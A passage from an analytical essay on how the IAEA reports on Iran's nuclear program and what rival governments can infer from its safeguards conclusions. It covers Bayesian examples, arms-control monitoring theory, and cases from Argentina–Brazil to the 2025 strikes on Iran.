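Isfahan also has a tunnel complex where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The Secretariat told the Board that commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance. It had also seen activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but couldn't tell from the pictures what the activity was.

The report also covers the IAEA's correspondence with Iran, which the Secretariat summarises by date and partly quotes. In early 2026 it went roughly like this:

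- On 29 January the IAEA asked for reports on the bombed plants and warned that without them, and without access, it wouldn't be able to conclude that there had been no diversion.
- On 2 February Iran answered that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".
- On 3 February Grossi replied that Iran couldn't make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.
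- On 6 February the IAEA asked to inspect the Isfahan tunnels and take an inventory of the uranium there. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.
- On 18 February the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant in Tehran if Iran preferred not to do it at the plant.

A government on the Board can judge from these letters who was being unreasonable, which it can't do from a standard sentence about "cooperation". For example, they show that the IAEA was flexible about where to examine the plant's design but not about its right to inspect. The Secretariat chooses which passages to quote, but Iran can ask the IAEA to circulate Iran's own full version, as it did with its complaint about confidentiality in 2021.

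New attacks began on 28 February, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. Its next report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), is dated 4 June. By then, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, from 1 to 3 June.

The IAEA could verify less in Iran in June than in February. In February the Secretariat wrote that it couldn't verify Iran's uranium stock "at the affected facilities". In June it left those words out, so the statement applied to the whole stock. In February it could also confirm that, as of late December, nobody was extracting plutonium or uranium from irradiated material at two sites in Tehran, but in June it couldn't confirm this.

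By the time of the thirteen-page report of 13 November, inspectors had made one more visit, to Bushehr in September. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the Secretariat was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant it had never inspected. It also reported new letters in which Iran ruled out talks on resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, but reaffirmed that it would meet its obligations in full once conditions allowed.

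### Why inability to verify isn't a finding of diversion

In the central sentence of its November 2026 report, the IAEA says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This is a statement about what inspectors know, not a diplomatic way of accusing Iran of diverting uranium.

The 440.9 kg of uranium could be in the Isfahan tunnels, or some of it could be buried at Fordow. Iran could also have moved it to another store to protect it from bombs, or to a secret plant to enrich it further for a weapon. Only the last is clearly diversion. Moving the uranium without telling the IAEA would break the reporting rules but wouldn't show that Iran meant to use it in a weapon. Pictures of trucks at a tunnel entrance are compatible with all four possibilities, so they don't help much.

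The Iranian news site Tabnak pointed out that the report didn't in itself prove that material had gone towards weapons.

But the wording got stronger over the year. In November 2025 the Secretariat called the unverified uranium a matter of "serious concern". In February and June 2026 it was a "proliferation concern", and by November a "serious proliferation concern". The January letter warned that the IAEA would be unable to reach certain conclusions if Iran didn't cooperate, and the November 2026 report said that it was unable to reach them. Each further month without a check made the old figure less informative, so the wording could get stronger without new evidence about where the uranium was.

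Under paragraph 19, the Board doesn't need proof of diversion before it acts. Otherwise, a state could avoid consequences by locking out the inspectors who might find the proof. But this means the Board can make the same finding against a state that hides uranium from inspectors to build a bomb and one that hides it because it expects another air raid. The instruction to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board is meant to help with this, but it works only if the state uses the opportunity.

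### What even these reports leave out

The Secretariat said it based its assessment of May 2025 on "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency". That phrase covers inspectors' measurements, scientific papers and documents from foreign intelligence services, and a reader can't tell how much depends on each. The Secretariat tends to be open about a source when naming it wouldn't expose anyone. When it reported the traffic at Isfahan, for example, it said that it had used commercial satellite pictures, which any government could buy and check.

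The Secretariat has good reason to protect its other sources. If it described a stolen document too closely, the government that shared it might lose its spy and would then stop sharing. But Board members can't test Iran's claim that some of the evidence is forged without knowing where it came from.

The Board doesn't see most of the sampling data either. The Secretariat may report that it found uranium particles at a site and that Iran's explanation didn't fit them, but it doesn't normally share the results for every sample, so even a country with good laboratories can't redo the analysis.

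The reports also contain no dissent. The Director General issues each one on behalf of the whole Secretariat. If half of an evaluation group thought the uranium was still at Isfahan and the other half thought Iran had moved it, the Board would read only that the IAEA couldn't establish where it was.

Some of what the reports leave out appears in interviews. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security complained that the Secretariat's latest report contained less about the uranium's location than Grossi had told journalists. That month Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been before the attacks, near the new Isfahan plant. The Secretariat wrote in the report that it couldn't provide any information on the stock's current whereabouts. It did mention that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the tunnels, but not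 how much.

The Secretariat could defend the difference by pointing out that an impression isn't a verified fact, and that the Board had asked for information on the *verification* of the stock, of which there was none. But I think the complaint is right on the main point. The Board had explicitly asked for locations, and the Secretariat could have given the amount last recorded at each site, with the date, followed by its best guess, labelled as such. The confidentiality rules don't explain the omission either, since they let Grossi tell the Board more than he may tell a journalist.

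### How the press gets the reports first

The first page of each report is marked "For official use only", but news agencies usually have the report the same day. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* carried an Associated Press story about the report of 12 November 2025 from a reporter who had seen it that Wednesday, the date on its cover. The same thing happened with the report of 27 February 2026. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) is time-stamped 10:13 UTC on 13 November, which is 11:13 a.m. in Vienna, where the Secretariat circulated the report that day.

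Somebody with access to GovAtom, the website for member governments, apparently shows the report to a reporter. The stories describe the report as "seen by" the news agency and don't identify who shared it. GovAtom has so many users that the Secretariat has little hope of finding out who it was.

Publication can benefit Iran as well as its opponents. Tabnak printed a Persian text of the November 2026 report and advertised it as an exclusive. It didn't name its source, and Iran's government was among those with a copy. A state that objects to publication in principle may still prefer its citizens to read the whole text rather than the passages that Western news agencies pick out.

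The Board normally releases the reports itself soon afterwards. It released the November 2025 report after eight days, the February report after five and the June report after six. Officially, the public gets the Iran reports about a week after members do, but in practice the gap is a few hours.

The official release still matters, because a leak usually gives the public only extracts, chosen in a hurry. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), as PBS published it, says Iran and the United States bombed Iran's plants, where it must mean Israel and the United States. Nobody could have noticed from the early stories that the words "at the affected facilities" had disappeared between February and June, because that requires comparing both full texts.

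Leaks probably also affect what the Secretariat writes. It knows that any report it sends the Board about Iran will reach the press the same day, so it has a reason to save its more tentative judgements for private briefings, which leave less of a record. Board members may then learn less from the report than they would if it stayed confidential.

One small example of the problem is the November 2026 report, which journalists were quoting the day the Secretariat circulated it. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and Iran wrote to the IAEA to stress that its information must stay confidential. Grossi replied on Thursday 12 November that the agency would protect it. The Secretariat described his letter in the report, which it circulated the next day.

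## What a rival can infer from a conclusion without the data

The IAEA reports on few countries in as much detail as it does on Iran. A government worried about a neighbour other than Iran usually has only the IAEA's standard sentence, that the neighbour's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The reassurance this should give depends largely on how likely inspectors would have been to notice if the sentence were false, and the IAEA doesn't publish that probability.

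### A clean report in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance a country is cheating. Honest countries get a clean report 95% of the time, and in the other 5% a broken camera or a lost document prevents one.

Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would cheat and 900 would be honest, and 855 of the honest ones would get a clean report. If inspectors catch 80% of the cheats, the other 20 also get a clean report, so cheats make up 20 of the 875 countries with one, or about 2.3%. If inspectors catch only 20%, 80 cheats get a clean report and make up 80 of 935, or about 8.6%. The rival reads the same sentence in both cases, but it can lower its 10% estimate of cheating by more than three quarters if the inspectors are good and by only about a seventh if they are poor.

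For any starting suspicion, the rule is:

**odds of cheating after a clean report = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ 0.95**

At a detection rate of 5%, a rival would learn nothing from the report about whether a country is cheating, because 95% of cheats would get a clean report, the same share as among honest countries.

Several clean years in a row look more impressive than one, but they may not be. This table starts from the same 10% suspicion:

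| Yearly chance of catching a cheat | After one clean report | After five, if each year is a fresh chance | After five, if the same blind spot recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | under 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 8.6% |

(The last column assumes that an honest country's result also repeats from year to year.)

Each random check of plutonium cans is a nearly independent chance to detect a violation, since inspectors pick different cans each time. A hidden enrichment plant is closer to the last column. If inspectors missed it this year because nothing led them to the right site, they will probably miss it next year too. Twenty years of the IAEA's best conclusion may therefore give a country's neighbours as many as twenty independent pieces of evidence, or little more than one.

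The rival is even worse off if it has to guess the detection rate. Suppose it thinks 80% and 20% are equally likely. After one clean report, its suspicion is 5.5%, the same as if it knew the rate was 50%. But after five fresh chances to detect cheating, its suspicion is still 2.3%, against 0.4% if it knew the rate was 50%. Inspectors with an 80% detection rate would have caught almost every cheat by then, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the rate is 20%.

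Rivals also differ in how likely they thought cheating was before the report. A government that gave it even odds would still put the chance at 17% after a clean report from the good inspectors, and at 46% after one from the poor ones. The more a government suspects cheating, the harder it is to reassure with a one-sentence conclusion.

The detection rate also affects how much a rival can infer when a country fails to get a clean report. The chance that the country is cheating then rises to 64% with the good inspectors but only to 31% with the poor ones, who withhold clean reports mostly because of broken cameras and lost documents.

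Readers of the IAEA's conclusions have little basis for estimating how often its inspectors would detect a violation. The agency's numerical detection goals cover only declared plants, and its annual report no longer shows how often inspectors meet those goals.

### How much inspection both sides can accept

If a rival asked to see everything, the inspected state would often refuse. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain the reasons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They start by asking why rivals rarely agree not to build weapons, when weapons are expensive and both sides should usually be better off with such an agreement.

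In one model, a state may secretly try to build a new weapon, and its rival may respond with sanctions, an attack or more weapons of its own. The two can avoid this with a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the rival rewards it with a better settlement of their dispute. If the rival catches the first state cheating, the reward stops.

The deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the cost of the attempt, the condition in the model comes to:

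**[p + d × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G**

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, *d* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, *R* is the reward the state would lose, and *G* is what it would gain from having the weapon. The state loses the reward even if it succeeds, because its new weapon then becomes known. Suppose the weapon is worth five times the reward. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, *d* must be at least 44%. If the state is more skilled and the chance is 15%, *d* must be at least 71%.

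Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Sometimes the rival can meet it with its own spies and satellites. Battleships between the world wars, for example, were too big to hide. When those aren't enough, the rival needs the other state's cooperation, which usually means letting in inspectors.

Inspectors who confirm that a military base has no banned weapons may also learn where its air defences are and how few of them work. If the rival learns enough, it may do better by attacking than by keeping to the deal. The inspected state won't accept monitoring that reveals that much, and this limit is the security requirement. A deal therefore needs a level of monitoring that gives the rival enough detection without making the inspected state unsafe. If the rival needs 44% detection and the state is safe up to 60%, they can agree on a level in between. If the state is safe only up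 to 40%, they can't agree, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible and would never require perfect monitoring. So in their account, the obstacle to a deal is the militarily useful information that inspectors learn by accident.

How bad the conflict gets depends on what is being limited and where. A ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium can be checked less intrusively than a ban on turning them into weapons. Production takes large plants, which are few, slow and hard to disguise. Assembling a weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of dozens of military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them. Inspections pose little risk to a country where private companies own the plants and newspapers already report on the government. They pose a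 much greater risk where the army owns the plants and also protects the ruler.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three very different settings: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the wars, and the Cold War. Their evidence that officials worried about it is persuasive. Their evidence on how dangerous the inspections really were is weaker, since officials can use security as an excuse. By their own account, the Soviet leadership eventually decided that its generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

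### Putting a third party in between

Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a third party all the access it needs and having it tell the rival only whether the state is complying. They note that, in principle, this removes the conflict entirely. In practice, both sides have to trust the third party, for different reasons.

The inspected state fears that a rival's spies will get in among the inspectors. The United States reportedly spied on Iraq through the UN commission that inspected it in the 1990s. Withholding data from the published report doesn't prevent this, because the spies see the data before the report comes out. A state that expects spies will keep inspectors out of its most sensitive buildings, and the detection rate will fall.

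The rival fears that the third party will find cheating and not report it. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors notice 80% of cheats, but their organisation reports only half of what they notice. The rival should then treat the detection rate as 40%, and a clean report lowers its suspicion from 10% to 6.6% instead of 2.3%. The rival can't tell an organisation that withholds findings from one that misses cheating, because both issue the same clean report.

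Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that both sides know the detection rate. But when a third party filters the results, only the inspected state has a fair idea of it. That state knows how many inspectors came, which rooms they entered and how long they stayed, though not which satellite images or tips they had. The rival knows almost none of this. Good inspections could therefore deter a state from cheating and still leave its rival nervous enough to arm.

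### Intelligence that governments won't publish

The third party gets information from the inspected state, but some of the most useful information comes from that state's rivals. A government that has photographed a secret nuclear plant often wants everyone to know about it, but publishing the photograph would reveal what its satellites can see. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*.

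A government faces a hard choice about exposing a violation when it would gain something by doing so, called an incrimination benefit, but lose something when others change their behaviour in response, called an adaptation cost. It stays silent if there is no benefit, and publishes what it knows if there is a benefit but no cost.

Disclosing evidence can do a lot of damage. After the Kennedy administration published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the CIA director circulated a damage assessment that found the disclosures had weakened American intelligence collection. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons program, but did not disclose them.

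In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why publishing the conclusion without the photograph works badly. Other governments can't follow up a claim without details, and they won't believe it from a government with an obvious interest in the result.

Carnegie and Carson's answer is an international organisation that receives intelligence in confidence, checks it, and publishes only its conclusions. The organisation needs a reputation for being technical and impartial, and its security must be good but not perfect. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems, but shared information anyway because most other countries couldn't.

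This helps explain why the IAEA's secrecy rules protect its informants as well as the states it inspects. But the argument about omitted details also applies to the IAEA. When the United States makes a claim without releasing the data, readers doubt it because they can't check it and suspect the motive. They can't check the IAEA's claims without the data either, so those claims are credible only if readers don't suspect the agency's motive. A government that considers the IAEA a tool of the West therefore has as much reason to doubt its claims as those of the United States.

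### The evidence from the IAEA

Carnegie and Carson applied the argument to nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and tested it on the IAEA in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of the book. They gathered new data on the intelligence governments had given the agency and analysed every nuclear proliferation case. They concluded that as the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

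The first finding is believable. A government that trusts the IAEA to protect secrets should share more of them, and the IAEA did receive important intelligence on Iran. But the causes are hard to separate. The IAEA tightened its confidentiality rules in 1997, the same year its Board approved the additional protocol and after Iraq had made hidden programs everyone's main worry, so governments had several new reasons to share at once. They also don't announce everything they share, so any count of these disclosures is likely to be incomplete.

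The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. Governments may have built fewer secret plants because they expected the IAEA to hear about them. They may also have hidden their plants better, which would also lower the number suspected. Neither finding shows whether rivals believed the IAEA's conclusions, which is a separate question from whether they gave it information.

Carnegie and Carson point out that their own solution has a drawback, because governments can give the IAEA intelligence on their enemies and withhold it on their friends. A clean report is therefore stronger evidence for some countries than for others. Suppose tips raise the detection rate from 20% to 80% for a country whose enemies have good intelligence, while the rate for a friend of those enemies stays at 20%. Both countries get the standard sentence, but the second country's neighbours should be much less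 reassured than the first's.

A government that supplies intelligence also has to avoid counting it twice. If it sent the IAEA a tip and the IAEA later expresses concern, that concern may be partly based on the tip. The government has learned a lot if inspectors went to the place and found uranium, but nothing new if the IAEA is only repeating the suspicion. It may not be able to tell which happened from a short conclusion.

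### The case for telling rivals little

The main argument for short reports is that states will allow more thorough inspections if less is shared. Suppose a state would allow an inspection that was 80% effective if the results stayed with the IAEA, but only 20% effective if they went to every government. A rival who got all the data from the weaker inspection would be left with a suspicion of 8.6%. A rival who got one sentence from the stronger inspection, without knowing which kind it was, would be left with a suspicion of 5.5%, and so would have better grounds for trusting the state despite knowing less about the inspection.

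The argument's weak point is its assumption that confidentiality gets inspectors that much more access. Three states restricted access in 2019 even though the Secretariat kept them anonymous, so confidentiality doesn't always secure access. But without any confidentiality, inspectors would probably get far less, since states asked for more protection each time they agreed to show more.

Short reports also protect intelligence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy agencies and inspectors, but that effective verification of arms control needs it. Spy agencies worry about exposing their sources, and inspectors worry about being used for someone else's ends. A critic can accept all this and still want more published, because most of what the IAEA knows comes from states' own accounts and its inspectors. The IAEA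 could, for example, report how many visits inspectors missed in one country without exposing a spy in another.

A third reason for secrecy is that cheats would learn from detailed reports where to hide things. This is a good argument for withholding camera positions and the satellite search plan. It is less convincing for what happens inside a declared plant, because the operator watches the inspectors work and knows their habits better than any foreign diplomat could.

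Exposing violations can also damage the rules. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that it makes cheating look more common and more threatening, which may lead other states to cheat too. Governments that enforce the rules therefore sometimes keep quiet about violations. This may be sensible for them, but the IAEA can't do the same, because once readers suspect that it hides violations to protect the treaty, its clean reports lose value for every country, including the honest ones. The paper's formal model treats the IAEA as a monitor that can't hide a violation. The IAEA's Statute requires roughly that, but the agency can't report what governments never tell it and its own inspectors don't find.

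### The case for telling them more

Outsiders can't correct mistakes they can't see. If every member of an evaluation group wrongly believes that a certain kind of plant would show up on satellite images, the group will repeat the error every year and keep reporting no problems.

Chances to compare the IAEA's view with the truth are rare. One came in 2018, when Israeli agents stole Iran's archive of its old weapons work. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, could then compare Iran's own papers with the IAEA's earlier reporting (FDD, 2019), but outsiders can't rely on such thefts to check the agency's work.

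The United States, Russia and a few other countries have good intelligence services and already check the IAEA's work. Defenders of the IAEA can argue that these governments would complain if it missed something they knew about, but the governments may want to keep quiet. The countries that depend most on the IAEA can't check its work themselves.

Some critics worry more about bias than honest error. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports that Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked in the Secretariat, called the IAEA's lack of a transparent process for receiving and authenticating intelligence a structural weakness. Without such a process, a forged document could lead to an unfair accusation, and a friendly government's silence could lead to a clean report that a state hasn't earned. Defenders usually point to the IAEA's reputation for technical work, but that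 reputation should rest on a record of being right, which readers can't check while the supporting files stay closed.

Short reports also give a government that allows inspectors full access the same conclusion as one that allows as little as it can, so the more open government earns no extra trust for the inconvenience. The IAEA partly avoids this by having a stronger conclusion for states that accept the additional protocol. More grades would reward openness further, and rivals could learn something about the quality of the inspection without seeing any measurements.

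Publishing inspectors' performance, as Heinonen proposes, would help in a similar way. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts wanted the IAEA to develop clearer measures of how well safeguards work. The agency could also report how often inspectors get the access they ask for.

Such figures could narrow a rival's guess, though they wouldn't settle the matter. In the invented example, a rival who thought strong and weak inspection equally likely had a suspicion of 5.5% after one clean report. If performance figures made it 90% sure that the inspection was strong, the same report would lower its suspicion to about 3%, even if it saw no measurements from the plant.

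## Whether rivals have been reassured in practice

Governments don't publish how likely they think a neighbour is to cheat, but their actions after a clean report are usually on record and give some idea of whether it changed their minds. These actions are an imperfect guide, since a government may stay calm because it has a powerful ally, or attack for reasons that have little to do with what inspectors found.

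### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear program that worried the other. Neither had joined the NPT, which both considered unfair. IAEA safeguards covered plants they had bought abroad but not those they had built themselves, and both were secretly learning to enrich uranium. An IAEA conclusion about either country therefore left out the plants its neighbour most wanted to know about.

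Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu shortly before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil gave Argentina similar notice in 1987. In July 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, around Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre. In 1991 the two countries founded a joint inspectorate in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). An agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA came into force in 1994.

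ABACC has a small permanent staff and borrows its inspectors from the nuclear organisations of Argentina and Brazil. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's plants. They often work alongside IAEA inspectors and share equipment with them, but each agency has to reach its own conclusion. A commission with two members from each country supervises ABACC and hears about any discrepancies.

A Brazilian inspector at an Argentine plant works for ABACC and isn't supposed to take the plant's secrets back to Brazil. But she returns to her job there knowing how thorough the inspection was, whether the operators let her into every room she asked to see, and how hard it would have been to fool her. Her government can therefore form a reasonable idea of how likely inspectors are to notice cheating at a declared Argentine plant, while a country that relies on the IAEA's standard sentence has to guess.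 Obstruction is also riskier under ABACC, because a country that shuts its neighbour's inspectors out of a building can expect the same treatment in return.

Argentina and Brazil learn only a limited amount about each other's programs. Brazil keeps covers over its centrifuges, which hide them from both IAEA and ABACC inspectors. Neither country has accepted an additional protocol, so the IAEA's conclusion for each covers only declared material. Brazil also plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine, whose fuel it may take out of ordinary safeguards. In his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi reported that the Secretariat was still discussing the Brazilian and Australian naval plans. Argentina takes part in the Brazilian arrangements through ABACC, but Australia's neighbours have no similar role.

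Most of the trust between Argentina and Brazil came before ABACC's inspections, so ABACC didn't end their rivalry. By 1991 the two countries had settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and elected presidents had replaced the generals in both. In 1990 Brazil's president had publicly closed a shaft that the air force had dug for a nuclear test. ABACC probably helped the trust last, since the inspections have continued even when the two presidents openly disliked each other. But neither country has had much reason to want a bomb since 1991, so nobody knows how well ABACC would work if one of them did.

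### South Korea's confession in 2004

In August 2004, six months after its additional protocol came into force, South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear experiments it had never declared. Scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. Others had extracted about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The IAEA had partly prompted the disclosure, because its samples had already shown traces of plutonium and its inspectors had been asking to see the laser laboratories.

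The Director General's report to the Board that November gave the amounts and dates. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. The Board made no finding of non-compliance, noting that the quantities were small and the experiments seemed to have stopped.

Japanese officials criticised the experiments and wanted a full inquiry, but Japan did not respond with nuclear measures of its own. China's reaction was also mild. The figures probably helped, since 0.7 grams is much less alarming than "undeclared plutonium". Japan also had reason to stay calm because the United States, which had troops in both Japan and South Korea, had pressed South Korea into giving up a weapons program in the 1970s, and Japan could expect it to do so again.

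North Korea reacted very differently. It accused Washington of a double standard and warned of an arms race in the region. It also cited the experiments as a reason to stay away from the six-country talks on its own nuclear program due that September. The talks didn't resume until July 2005. A fraction of a gram of plutonium is unlikely to have frightened a government that was building bombs itself. North Korea also had reason to wait for the American presidential election that November, and the experiments gave it a respectable excuse to delay.

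Both neighbours knew roughly the same facts about the experiments, but their reactions depended much more on their relations with South Korea and the United States than on the IAEA's findings.

### Why clean reports didn't save the Iran deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA reported every quarter on whether Iran was within the deal's limits, which gave the United States much more than a standard sentence about Iran. The agency also reported small lapses, which made the rest more believable. Twice in 2016, for example, Iran had slightly more heavy water than the 130 tonnes it was allowed. Otherwise the reports showed Iran keeping to the limits, and senior American officials broadly agreed.

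President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal anyway on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He had refused to certify the deal to Congress the previous October. His administration argued then that Iran was getting too much sanctions relief for what it gave in return, and didn't rely on a technical violation. IAEA reports on whether Iran was keeping the deal couldn't settle whether the deal was a good one.

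Israel had meanwhile produced evidence about Iran's past weapons work from the archive its agents stole in 2018. They took 55,000 pages and 183 discs from a Tehran warehouse on the night of 31 January, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). The IAEA had concluded in 2015 that Iran's weapons work hadn't gone beyond studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The papers showed that by 2003 Iran had a weapon design and plans for five warheads. They also included "deception folders", in which officials recorded what they had told inspectors so that they could keep their accounts consistent.

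These papers were a good reason to doubt Iran's honesty, and therefore to want stronger evidence that it had no undeclared plants, though they didn't show that it was breaking the deal in 2018. Trump mentioned them when he announced the withdrawal, but they can't have been the main cause, because in mid-January, more than two weeks before the break-in, he had threatened to leave unless others fixed the deal.

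FDD also accused the IAEA's leaders of avoiding awkward questions in Iran for fear of undermining the deal. More clean reports won't reassure a critic who believes this, because each one looks like further evidence of the agency's reluctance. The suspicion has some basis, since an agency that knows its report could end an agreement has a motive to be gentle, even if it never acts on it.

Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had the same reports and stayed in the deal. They had negotiated it and wanted it to last, so their decision doesn't prove that the reports persuaded them. But the deal was easier to defend while the IAEA was confirming that Iran complied. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

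### The attack of June 2025

In June 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had tried to clean up three undeclared places where inspectors had found man-made uranium particles. He also said that the IAEA couldn't ignore Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium.

The Secretariat's written assessment also offered some reassurance. As Darya Dolzikova points out in *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, it found no credible sign of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear program. Grossi did not repeat this in his opening remarks on Iran. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with eleven abstentions, and Israel attacked early the next morning.

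In *Operation Rising Lion*, a speech announcing Israel's attack on Iran, Prime Minister Netanyahu (2025) did not mention the IAEA. He said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. He also cited Iran's missiles and its calls for Israel's destruction.

The figure of nine bombs fits the IAEA's own estimate of the stock, about ten significant quantities. But the IAEA had seen no evidence for the claim about recent steps towards a weapon, which Netanyahu apparently based on Israeli intelligence. That claim was what made the threat sound urgent, and other governments couldn't check it.

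Israel did use the Board's finding to justify its attack a few days later. Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, passed on a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar to the Security Council. Sa'ar wrote that "reliable intelligence" had shown Iran speeding up secret work on nuclear weapons, and only then added that the Board had found Iran in non-compliance. He called the attack the last opportunity to stop Iran from getting them. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility* is wrong to report that Israel didn't use the resolution to justify the attack, though it's fair to say that Israel didn't rely on it much.

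The Board's vote can't have prompted Israel to start preparing the attack. Planning strikes on dozens of targets takes longer than a night, and Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024. Israel had by then badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences. Trump had also given Iran sixty days to reach an agreement, which ended around the day of the vote. The vote may have affected which morning Israel chose, but there were other reasons to attack then.

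The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The official explanation, in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), was that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith or stop enriching uranium beyond what power stations need. The letter also covers decades of Iranian hostility but does not mention the IAEA. Vice President JD Vance, however, had cited the agency's non-compliance finding five days before the strikes, Al Jazeera reports, adding that the IAEA was "hardly a rightwing organization". He was clearly using the agency's reputation to persuade people who distrusted his government.

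American intelligence agencies had been more reassuring than Vance. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon, but in June Trump said she was wrong. A president who overrules his own intelligence agencies is unlikely to be persuaded by international inspectors.

### Did the IAEA prepare the ground?

Iran thinks the IAEA's reporting contributed to Israel's decision to go to war. After the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a current weapons effort, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that this was "too late". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes him as accusing Grossi of obscuring the truth in a biased report, which Western governments then turned into a resolution and Israel used as a "final pretext" for war. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi accused Grossi of directly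 helping the resolution pass, according to Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025).

Grossi answered that the IAEA's findings "cannot serve as a basis for any military action". Ynet News' *IAEA chief, after Iran threat* quotes him as calling military action a political decision that "has nothing to do with what we say".

Iran is right about some of the politics. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and the Board had ordered the assessment behind it. Dolzikova, writing for RUSI, accepts that the Board's vote was political but finds the charge against the Secretariat unconvincing, because its experts had reported the same problems for years under several Directors General. The Secretariat also hadn't hidden the reassuring finding, since it was in the written report, although Grossi could have given it more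 prominence.

Still, Grossi's answer goes too far. What the IAEA reported may have had little effect on Israel's decision, but Sa'ar and Vance both used it to defend the use of force. According to the United Nations' *9936th Meeting (PM)*, a summary of the Security Council's debate on the day of the attack, Denmark's delegate found it disturbing that the IAEA couldn't give assurance about Iran's program. Slovenia's delegate had similar concerns but objected to strikes on civilian nuclear plants. Governments could use the same finding to argue for pressure on Iran or for sending the inspectors back.

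At one of the three undeclared places, a rival helped to produce evidence that it later cited. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Inspectors later found uranium particles there. The 2025 assessment included the site and led to the Board's finding, which Israel cited at the Security Council. The finding still added to Netanyahu's claim, because inspectors had collected the particles themselves.

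Iran's most serious accusation is that the IAEA helped Israel find its targets. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that the first site hit made fuel plates for a research reactor and that only the IAEA had known its location, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025). No public evidence supports the accusation. Iranian engineers at the site must also have known its location. Israel must have had other sources of intelligence too, because it killed leading nuclear scientists in their homes, and the IAEA doesn't collect home addresses.

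The accusation matters even if it's false, because a state will show inspectors less if it believes the accusation. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the attack. President Masoud Pezeshkian asked his French counterpart what guarantee Iran had that its plants wouldn't be attacked again if it cooperated. Dolzikova considers this a reasonable question, but she also notes that Iran had been limiting inspectors' access for years, so nobody can know whether full openness would have prevented the attack. That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged plants around Tehran but to none of the bombed ones. The attack therefore left Israel and the United States with less information from inspectors about the uranium that had worried them.

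### War again in 2026

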